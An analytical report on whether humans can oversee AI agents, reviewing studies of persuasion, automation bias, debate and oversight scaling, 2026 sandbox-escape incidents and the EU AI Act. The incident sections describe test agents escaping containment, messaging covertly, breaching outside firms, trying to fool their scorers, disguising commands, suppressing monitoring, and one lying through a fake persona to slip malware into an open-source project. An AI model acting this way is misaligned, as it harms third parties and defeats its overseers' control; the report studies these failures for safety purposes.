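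When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often. This gives some experimental support to the feedback loop that worried Mitchell and colleagues, in which careless approvals train the next agent to produce work that is easy to approve. The support is limited because the models were small by 2026 standards, the programming model was trained to pass two simple tests as a stand-in for human ratings, and the study didn't vary time limits or compare reviewers of different ability. Still, the models had hardly improved at the tasks, so a catch rate can fall a long way even when the capability gap barely grows.

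### Can an agent talk its reviewer round?

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) told AI systems to persuade people, an instruction Wen's models were not given. They compared the systems with strong human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to research them, and the most persuasive could win £1,000.

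The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

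Volume seems to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of *accurate* claims. People were also very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had made things up.

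These findings are weaker evidence about approval boxes than they may seem. Nobody in these experiments authorised an action, and a user can check a command against what she asked for, whereas a political opinion has no correct answer to check it against. An approval box also contains only a command and perhaps a line of description, which leaves little room for a large number of claims. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands in an experiment that wasn't designed to persuade them, so persuasion isn't needed to explain why people click "yes".

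The finding matters more when a user reads a long plan or report, or asks an agent to justify itself. The agent can then make many more claims than she has time to check, and she probably won't sense which are false. Limiting how much an agent may write in support of a request might help, since a similar limit removed the AI systems' advantage over the debaters, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test this on approvals. They found that the effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a later change of mind doesn't undo a command the agent has already run.

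### Doctors and a failing AI

Reviewers can also defer to a system that is worse than they are. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told the participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation. During the experiment, it was correct on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

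The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only six mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly whether it had changed.

The 58% is better than it sounds. Each recording had two possible answers and the system was always wrong about the last ten, so every correct answer meant rejecting bad advice. Participants caught 58% of the errors, about four times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But most of them didn't report that the system had broken down. They could reject one wrong output after another without drawing a conclusion about the system itself, and someone deciding whether to shut down an agent needs to draw that conclusion.

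Half of the participants had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the advice, which is one of the safeguards Green thought might help. Once the system began to fail, seeing its advice made these participants less accurate than they had been alone. Their confidence in their own first judgements also fell, although those judgements stayed equally accurate throughout. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants had begun to doubt themselves instead of the system. On the last ten recordings, those who decided first scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the advice first.

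Other evidence on this safeguard is mixed. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites an earlier trial in which a similar technique did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI system's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view.

Doctors can also be misled by AI errors, even after training. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

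The heart-sound study was a laboratory exercise with no patient to examine, and few real systems decline so fast. In the last block, the researchers also deliberately mismatched the sound with its picture on the screen, so it isn't clear what caused the results there. But the first block is also a problem for supporters of oversight. The system was right 90% of the time and the physicians using it were right 81% of the time, so involving a person made the result worse. Similarly, most bail judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, raises the possibility that AI alone could do better in clinical practice generally.

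### Where checking is easier than doing

Those who reply that checking can be easier than doing are sometimes right. The programming problems that Wen and colleagues used came with an average of 34 tests each, written by people with no time limit. Those tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the student reviewers' own tests. Anybody could run them, but writing them took skill and time that the reviewers lacked.

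If an agent writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a small program can check every line, so no human has to follow the argument. But someone still has to read the statement that the agent proved, because it may leave out part of what the user wants. Suppose a user wants a program that sorts a list of names, and the agent proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement.

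People can sometimes check a claim without understanding it. Suppose a woman who can't tell red from green holds two balls, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, the friend could only guess, and he would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers she can be nearly certain that the balls differ, although she still can't see the difference.

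Computer scientists call this an interactive proof, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies the idea to people questioning language models. Its guarantees depend on how often a single check passes a false claim and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying it out. With the balls, a single check passes a false claim half the time, but repeating the check makes that error unlikely. Human error is harder to correct. If the woman misremembers one round in twenty, an honest friend will seem to fail at least one of ten rounds about 40% of the time. She would then have to tolerate some wrong answers and play more rounds, which would be hard for a reviewer who is already tired.

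For much of what agents do, nobody has found a check like this. In security, a test shows that a program behaves properly on the inputs somebody thought of, but a reviewer needs to know that *no* input will make it do harm. In open-ended research, there may be no answer to compare with, and a worthless experiment can look as sensible as a good one until someone has run it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes a similar limit when AI systems check each other's reasoning step by step. The good results come mainly from mathematics and code, where individual steps can be right or wrong, but open-ended agent work often has no such steps.

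Within an hour, coding agents do both work that a user can check and work that she can't. She may be able to verify that a function returns the right number but have no way to verify that the whole design is secure. The reply therefore works for only parts of the job, and a reviewer needs to know which parts those are.

### Help from other AI systems

If the reviewer can't check the work alone, another AI system might help her. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that each system would expose false arguments by the other that the judge would miss on her own.

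*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports the best result with human judges. The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. AI debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could show the judges verified quotations. Judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases, and 60% without help. In earlier research, people who could read the text scored 89% on questions of this kind. When AI models judged, more persuasive debaters made the verdicts more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

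But these judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, and quotations could supply what they were missing. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on nine tasks. On several, including mathematics and logic, the judge saw the same material as the stronger models but was less able. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. However, they did little or no better with debate than when answering alone, unless they were missing information.

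Kenton and colleagues also tried letting a single adviser choose which answer to defend. The judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen correctly or not. This resembles an agent's request for approval, where the agent has already decided what to do and explains its decision to a less able reviewer. When a second system argued the other side, the judges got much better at rejecting wrong answers, though slightly worse at accepting correct ones.

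Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report a more encouraging result when the judge is actually less skilled than the model it judges. One model solves a programming problem or logic puzzle, a second model (the critic) agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model decides whether it is correct. In one pairing, the judge could solve 12.5% of the puzzles itself and the stronger model 62.5%. Adding the critic improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong solutions.

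In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to note the critic's objection without checking it. Those judges verified less after the critic joined. A second opinion can evidently replace a reviewer's own checking instead of guiding it. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique was nearly as good as a full debate, so the method would take little computation. They tested only five pairings, though, and every problem had an answer that a program could verify.

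The best kind of help may depend on who is judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which the AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the cooperative procedure, while two stronger judges did slightly worse. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), larger or more varied AI judges don't make supervision trustworthy when verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. The AI judges detected errors more reliably if they had to commit to their own answer first. This is hard to apply when the work is beyond the reviewer's ability, because her own answer is likely to be wrong.

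### What happens as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how fast oversight deteriorates. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to supervise or catch an opponent, then fitted curves relating success in each game to general ability. They measured ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, on which a side with a 400-point lead should win about ten of every eleven contests.

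They then estimated how often a chain of supervision would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. With the best number of links and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates were as follows.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden enemy in a party game | 13.5% |
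| Finding a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Containing an AI system in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time in debate, so debate may not be the exception it appears to be. The estimates fall further as the ability gap widens. A chain also fails if any link fails, so three independent links that each work 80% of the time would all work only 51% of the time.

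These percentages shouldn't be applied to people. All the players were AI models, the researchers had told the opponents to misbehave, and success rates depend heavily on each game's rules. Many of the flaws hidden in the programs would have been obvious to a human. It is easier to believe the general trend, that a reviewer whose ability stays the same will do worse as the system she supervises improves, even with intermediate models to help her.

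Helpers also add little if they make the same mistakes as the reviewer. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes this point about doctors and language models, and it fits Anthropic's experiment. Automated reviewers are nevertheless in everyday use. The more elaborate methods have no documented use outside the laboratory. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no known case of a frontier AI company using them in production, and no known research on extending *human* oversight to large volumes of AI output.

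### Reading the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer could read that instead of asking another system. The debate experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues don't show whether this would help, because the judges saw only the finished arguments. Mitchell and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model actually reached its answer.

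Written reasoning also helps only if the reader can use it. Columbia DBMI's article reports that physicians use an AI system's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople and less experienced clinicians are more likely to let it replace their thinking. If the same holds for agents, written reasoning will help least when the agent's ability most exceeds the reviewer's.

Developers can train models to be easier to follow. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model learned to write solutions that a smaller model could check. They note that this method rewards legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. Legibility is still useful, since the students in Wen's study struggled once the code became hard to read.

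*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debate can contain only true statements and reach the correct verdict, yet still influence the judge through what it includes and how it frames the evidence. For example, a reviewer might correctly conclude that a new program passes its tests but also come away with the unjustified impression that it is ready for customers.

### The human's part

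Other AI systems can find errors for a reviewer, but they can't settle what she wanted. Somebody has to notice that the instruction "in alphabetical order" left out "with all the names still there". Somebody also has to decide which test would count as evidence, and treat an AI critic's objection as a reason to run it. These tasks take less technical ability than redoing the agent's work, but they still require attention and some understanding of the subject. If no check exists, the reviewer can refuse to let the agent act on the result, or limit the damage it can do if the result is wrong.

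Noticing that a system has deteriorated probably shouldn't depend on a physician's impressions at all, because a physician with few cases and little time can't easily see the decline. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers do more of this work, using tools that monitor a system's results across many patients. A programmer approving one agent's commands has a similarly limited view, while the company that runs the agent can compare thousands of sessions.

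## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about human supervision

Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outsiders. All three could read detailed logs of what their agents did, which gave them far more information than a user sees in an approval box, but somebody still had to read the logs and act on them.

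The tests had much in common. To measure how well a model can break into computer systems, evaluators give it a hacking exercise and switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Because the agent is supposed to attack something, it is harder for observers to tell when it has started attacking the wrong thing.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, took credentials and downloaded private code. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet.

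METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent three investigators to OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages through an internal service for installing software. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work.

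OpenAI had security monitoring and staff on call, but nobody approved the agents' steps. The company also had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had used the software mainly on its staff's coding agents, not on research runs.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

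The agents had taken administrative control of the service the day before. They kept it until 5 July, when responders investigated an outage that the agents' heavy activity had caused. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the people leading incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again and set up a new board.

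The advice of 27 June is the best evidence in these incidents for the critics' view of human reviewers. The responders correctly identified what the agents were doing, but the run continued, so the case would count as a miss in a catch rate. OpenAI does not explain the advice, though a network scan may have seemed normal in a test of hacking ability.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face either. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

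On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged odd activity in its own research systems, which its agents were also attacking. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. This was nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI might have taken longer to link its agents to the break-in if they had not also attacked its own systems, although Hugging Face's investigators had found an address belonging to OpenAI.

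The agents worked much faster than this. They went from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to administrative control of several groups of machines in under 13 hours. On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. (That day was a Sunday, and the alerts of 27 June and 5 July also fell on a weekend. OpenAI does not mention this as a factor.)

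Reading all 70,000 of the agents' messages at 30 seconds each would have taken 583 hours, which is nearly five people reading around the clock for the five days in which the agents sent them, but a small sample could have revealed the attack. METR estimates that by the afternoon of 11 July about 60% of the messages and files concerned it, so a person who opened five at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one that did. The reader would first have had to find the new board and then understand the agents' terse jargon.

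The volume of material to review was a bigger problem afterwards. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

The transcripts were not entirely trustworthy either. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, though only on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own. The agents were trying to deceive the scoring program, not a human reviewer, but a reviewer would have relied on the same kind of evidence.

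OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In preliminary tests on some of the runs, it also found that its automated reviewer for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These claims are plausible, but an incident that has already been studied is easier to catch than the next one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if it had led somebody to stop the run, and the alert of 27 June did not. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

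### Months without anyone noticing

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest cases were in April. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

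Nobody had been watching the runs as they happened. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, had left a connection open without either company realising. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

A model's written reasoning can be misleading, but a supervisor who read it in these incidents would have found clear warnings. In all four runs against one of the organisations, the model recognised that the system was real and carried on. In another run, a model wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. OpenAI likewise found that its models were highly explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring program. These examples may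 overstate how well reading the reasoning works, because misconduct that a model never mentions is also harder to find afterwards.

No person intervened in any of Anthropic's three incidents. In one, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. The registry's automatic security system removed it about an hour later, after 15 real systems had run it. In another, the model concluded on its own that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging because that model was the newest of the three, but acknowledges that three isolated cases are not a controlled comparison.

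Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone reading runs at random would have had to read more than 15,000 for an even chance of finding one of the six. The volume made this much harder than checking OpenAI's message board, where any handful of messages would have been enough. Yet once Anthropic had decided what to look for, the search took about a day. Nobody can read that many transcripts in a day, so software presumably did most of the searching, and Anthropic could probably have run a similar search in May.

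A case at OpenAI also took a long time to surface. In June, its agents gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least a month later, and reported it in September. These dates don't show who was meant to be watching the agents, what those supervisors could have seen, or what ended the access.

### A malicious change that people refused

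AISI's case is the only one in which people are known to have blocked an agent's attack while it was under way. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking exercise in which AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

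AISI's security team had general monitoring for unusual traffic, but nothing designed to watch the tests. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and on the morning of 28 July the monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*, the most serious sequence of actions lasted 34.5 hours.

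In that sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. The program is open source, so anyone can propose a change, but a maintainer must accept it before it takes effect. AISI writes that a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. Later reporting revealed that a bystander had warned the maintainer.

The bystander was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his portfolio after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, which carries a Reuters interview with him, reports that he came across the proposed change and posted a warning that it contained hidden malware. The agent insisted that the change was harmless and used a second account, posing as another person, to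 support its claim. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, Demir began to doubt himself, but he tested the code in isolation with an AI model's help and confirmed his suspicion. The maintainer closed the request.

Demir had several advantages over most users who click "approve". He could read the code that would run, whereas a developer shown `npm test` in an approval box sees only an instruction to run a script. The finished change would have no effect until the maintainer accepted it, so he had time to test it where it could do no harm. He was also reviewing a single request, not the latest of several hundred.

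Demir and the maintainer also had different motives from a developer supervising her own agent, because neither was waiting for the work. Demir thought he was dealing with a human hacker, because the other party was clearly lying to him. That suspicion would have made him more alert to tricks than someone who has got used to trusting an agent after months of working with it.

Together, Demir and the maintainer met all four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Demir had the knowledge and made the effort to use it, the maintainer had the power to refuse, and both wanted to keep the program safe. Demir could not have stopped the change alone, and the maintainer might have missed it without him.

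The episode is also relevant to Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that AI systems can out-persuade expert humans. The agent apparently made Demir less sure of himself, but he could test the code, and the test gave him an answer that didn't depend on who argued better.

One refusal is weak evidence about how often this kind of review works. Even reviewers as poor as Anthropic's paid testers would catch a single attempt about one time in seven. Demir found the change by accident, and nobody had assigned him to check anything. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow because it depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

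### How long it took to notice

The table gives the time from the agents' first serious act in each incident until the organisation running them noticed the activity. For the Hugging Face breach, the time ends when OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

| Incident | Agents acted | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's software service | 26 June | 27 June | 1 day |
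| AISI's unsanctioned actions | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Access to the Medicare portal | June | August | 1 to 3 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's breaches | April | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks |

Noticing quickly did not guarantee a quick response. The run in the table that was noticed fastest was the one OpenAI allowed to continue, and its agents kept control of the service for another eight days. AISI took longer to notice but then responded in only an hour, perhaps because the people who ran the test reviewed the activity themselves and found an attack on a real project.

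Most of the alarms came from side effects, such as an outage or odd network traffic. An agent with fewer side effects might have gone undetected for longer, as Anthropic's did. AISI and OpenAI have responded by building or expanding monitoring of what agents do during tests, and Anthropic plans to extend its own.

OpenAI and Anthropic both thought they had cut their agents off from the internet, which probably made watching them seem less urgent. Anthropic concedes that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk. A sandbox can therefore give people false reassurance, just as Green says human oversight does. Simon Willison's advice to limit what agents can reach is still sound, but somebody has to check that the limits hold.

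In their own accounts, the organisations blamed themselves and not a human operator, which differs from the pattern Elish describes. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and AISI blamed its own choices about internet access and monitoring. This may be because most of the tests had no operator whose decision anyone could blame. OpenAI's report mentions the on-call staff's advice but attributes the failure to the company's controls and procedures.

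### What incident reports cannot show

These cases can't establish how often human supervision fails. Nobody publishes a report when a developer refuses a dangerous command, so incident reports make supervision look worse than it is. They also leave out failures that nobody has found, which has the opposite effect. Anthropic found its breaches only because another company's incident led it to search, and other organisations may not have searched.

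Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from tests with reduced safeguards, and the developers say their commercial products would have behaved differently. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, for example, the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99 percent, though no outsider has confirmed that figure.

The number of bad runs doesn't measure oversight either. Agents misbehaved in 10 of AISI's 122 runs and in six of the 141,006 that Anthropic searched. AISI's rate is almost two thousand times higher, but the two organisations used different tests, gave agents different internet access and counted somewhat different things. Neither had a reviewer watching the runs, so the figures don't show how often reviewers fail to stop misbehaviour.

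The organisations responsible for the incidents also wrote most of the accounts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that AISI declined requests for an interview. METR's report is more independent, and METR took no payment for it, but OpenAI could remove non-public information. METR also admits that it kept in mind the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI writes that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find solutions to their exercises, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked.

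METR focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July and did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident. Its report therefore can't explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue, which is the decision that matters most for judging human supervision. METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents. These investigations would establish which safeguards were active and whether a company's planned fixes address the causes, and they could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

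### Speed, volume and capability

Speed mattered most in the Hugging Face breach. People who take several hours to understand an alert can't protect systems that agents take over in less than a day. OpenAI took nine days to connect the breach with its own agents. In AISI's case, speed gave the agent little advantage because it had to wait for a maintainer to accept its change.

Anthropic's breaches best illustrate the problem of volume. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and sometimes wrote down that their targets were real. A competent person who read one of the six runs would probably have recognised the problem, but those six were among 141,006 runs.

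None of the incidents clearly shows the capability gap that worried Bainbridge. Capability mattered most at OpenAI, where agents found previously unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them. But this got them past technical barriers, not past a reviewer who had tried and failed to follow their work. AISI's case is evidence against such a gap, because a student with another AI model's help exposed the work of one of the most capable models available.

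None of these incidents is known to have been a failure of action approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI let their agents run without asking a person before each step, so nobody had the chance to approve a harmful action by mistake. The critics therefore can't cite these tests as proof that approval fails, though supporters can't claim it would have prevented the attacks. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. They would have produced far more approval requests than its staff could read, and many of the dangerous ones would have looked like a normal part of a hacking test.

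The advice of 27 June came closest to a mistaken approval. It concerned a whole run and came after the agents had taken over the software service. The clearest case of an agent having to ask a person for approval was the change to myNetwork, which the maintainer refused.

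## What laws requiring human oversight can achieve with agents

The best-known law on human oversight, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, would not have required anyone to oversee the agents in those incidents. It doesn't apply until December 2027, and then only to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, mostly those intended for sensitive decisions about people. However, agents will do plenty of that work.

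Suppose a welfare office runs an agent that handles 2,000 applications for housing benefit a day. It opens each file, looks up the applicant's income, requests any missing documents, and proposes to grant or refuse the benefit. Ten caseworkers have to approve the proposals, so each gets 200 in an eight-hour day, or one every 2.4 minutes. If the agent takes 20 steps per application, the caseworkers don't have time to read the steps.

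### Article 14, clause by clause

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things.

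Clause (a) covers understanding what the system can and can't do and monitoring it, including for anomalies. A caseworker can learn from the provider that the agent often misreads handwritten payslips. But she sees only a tenth of the day's proposals, so if the agent began wrongly refusing self-employed applicants, she might notice a few odd cases but miss the pattern, much like the physicians advised by a failing AI system. The office could comply in substance if somebody tracked refusals across all applications. It could prove this by running a deliberately weakened agent on test files and timing how long staff took to notice.

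The agent must also be unable to interfere with the monitoring. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

Clause (b), on remaining aware of automation bias, is easy to satisfy formally. One training slide would make the caseworker aware of the bias, but she could still approve her 180th proposal of the day without reading it. A warning of this kind did little for the participants in *Looks Fine to Me*. *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that nobody has a clear standard for when an overseer recognises her own bias. A quiz could test whether the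 caseworker has heard of automation bias, but testing whether that knowledge helps her would require planting errors in the proposals she reviews.

Clause (c) is about interpreting the output correctly. The caseworker can do this in 2.4 minutes if the proposal shows which payslip puts the applicant over the income limit and lets her open it. She probably can't if the agent found two conflicting incomes, chose one, and reported only the result. An inspector could test this by stopping reviewers at random before they decide and asking them what the action will do and what it is based on. Many developers looking at `npm test` would fail, because the command doesn't show what it will do. The test would therefore expose bad interfaces as well as inattentive reviewers.

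Clause (d) concerns the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. A "refuse" button meets the wording of the clause, but to use that power the caseworker also needs time to decide the case by hand and a manager who won't punish her for falling behind. If Albright is right about Kentucky's judges, the caseworker needs some protection from blame as well. Reversal can come too late, since the office can correct a wrongly refused application next month, but the applicant may have lost her flat by then. The evidence that an office meets this clause is the catch rate, together with the share of good proposals that reviewers wrongly refuse. The second figure is needed because an office could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything.

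Clause (e) requires a way to interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt. One person can press a stop button however fast the agent works, but she has to know that it needs stopping. California's complaint against OpenAI describes an agent that escaped its sandbox on 20 September 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports the allegation that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in.

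All five clauses describe what the provider must make possible. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It sets no limit on their caseload. The welfare office could appoint experienced caseworkers, send them on a course, authorise them to refuse anything, and still give them 2.4 minutes per case. A court might decide that "support" includes time, but none can rule on that until the duty applies. *Automation bias in the AI Act* concludes that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For an agent, the context that goes unaddressed is largely the overseer's workload, which the provider doesn't control.

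The Act can be more precise, as it is for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera against a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. The real figure would be lower, because both would struggle with the same faces. But EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border control if they consider the requirement disproportionate, so the rule might not have helped in a case like the false match that led to the Detroit arrest.

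### Which agents the duty covers

Whether Article 14 applies depends on the system's intended purpose. Most software is covered only if that purpose is a use the Act lists in one of eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts can also qualify. Most of the listed uses involve the kinds of decision that Green's risk scores informed. An agent sold and used only for programming is generally not on the list, even if it can delete a company's customer records.

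In May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of these rules for consultation. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* would close the loophole that Green found in bans on "solely" automated decisions. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a listed purpose makes a system high-risk, so a provider can't take a system out of that category "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". Human involvement counts only as evidence that a system qualifies for some narrow exceptions, such as the one for preparatory work like indexing files.

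One exception, for software that looks for inconsistencies in decisions people have already made, depends on "proper" human review. The draft explains that proper review is "meaningful and comprehensive" and that the software should give information about each discrepancy, not just flag it. That information is helpful because a reviewer who knows why a case was flagged has something to check. But the explanation of proper review relies on "meaningful", a word that the policy documents Green studied left undefined.

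In the draft, the Commission also treats several components as one system if together they influence a decision about a person, and it applies this to agents that work through linked actions. A provider therefore couldn't avoid regulation by splitting the housing-benefit agent into a file-sorter, a letter-writer and a calculator, each too minor to regulate on its own.

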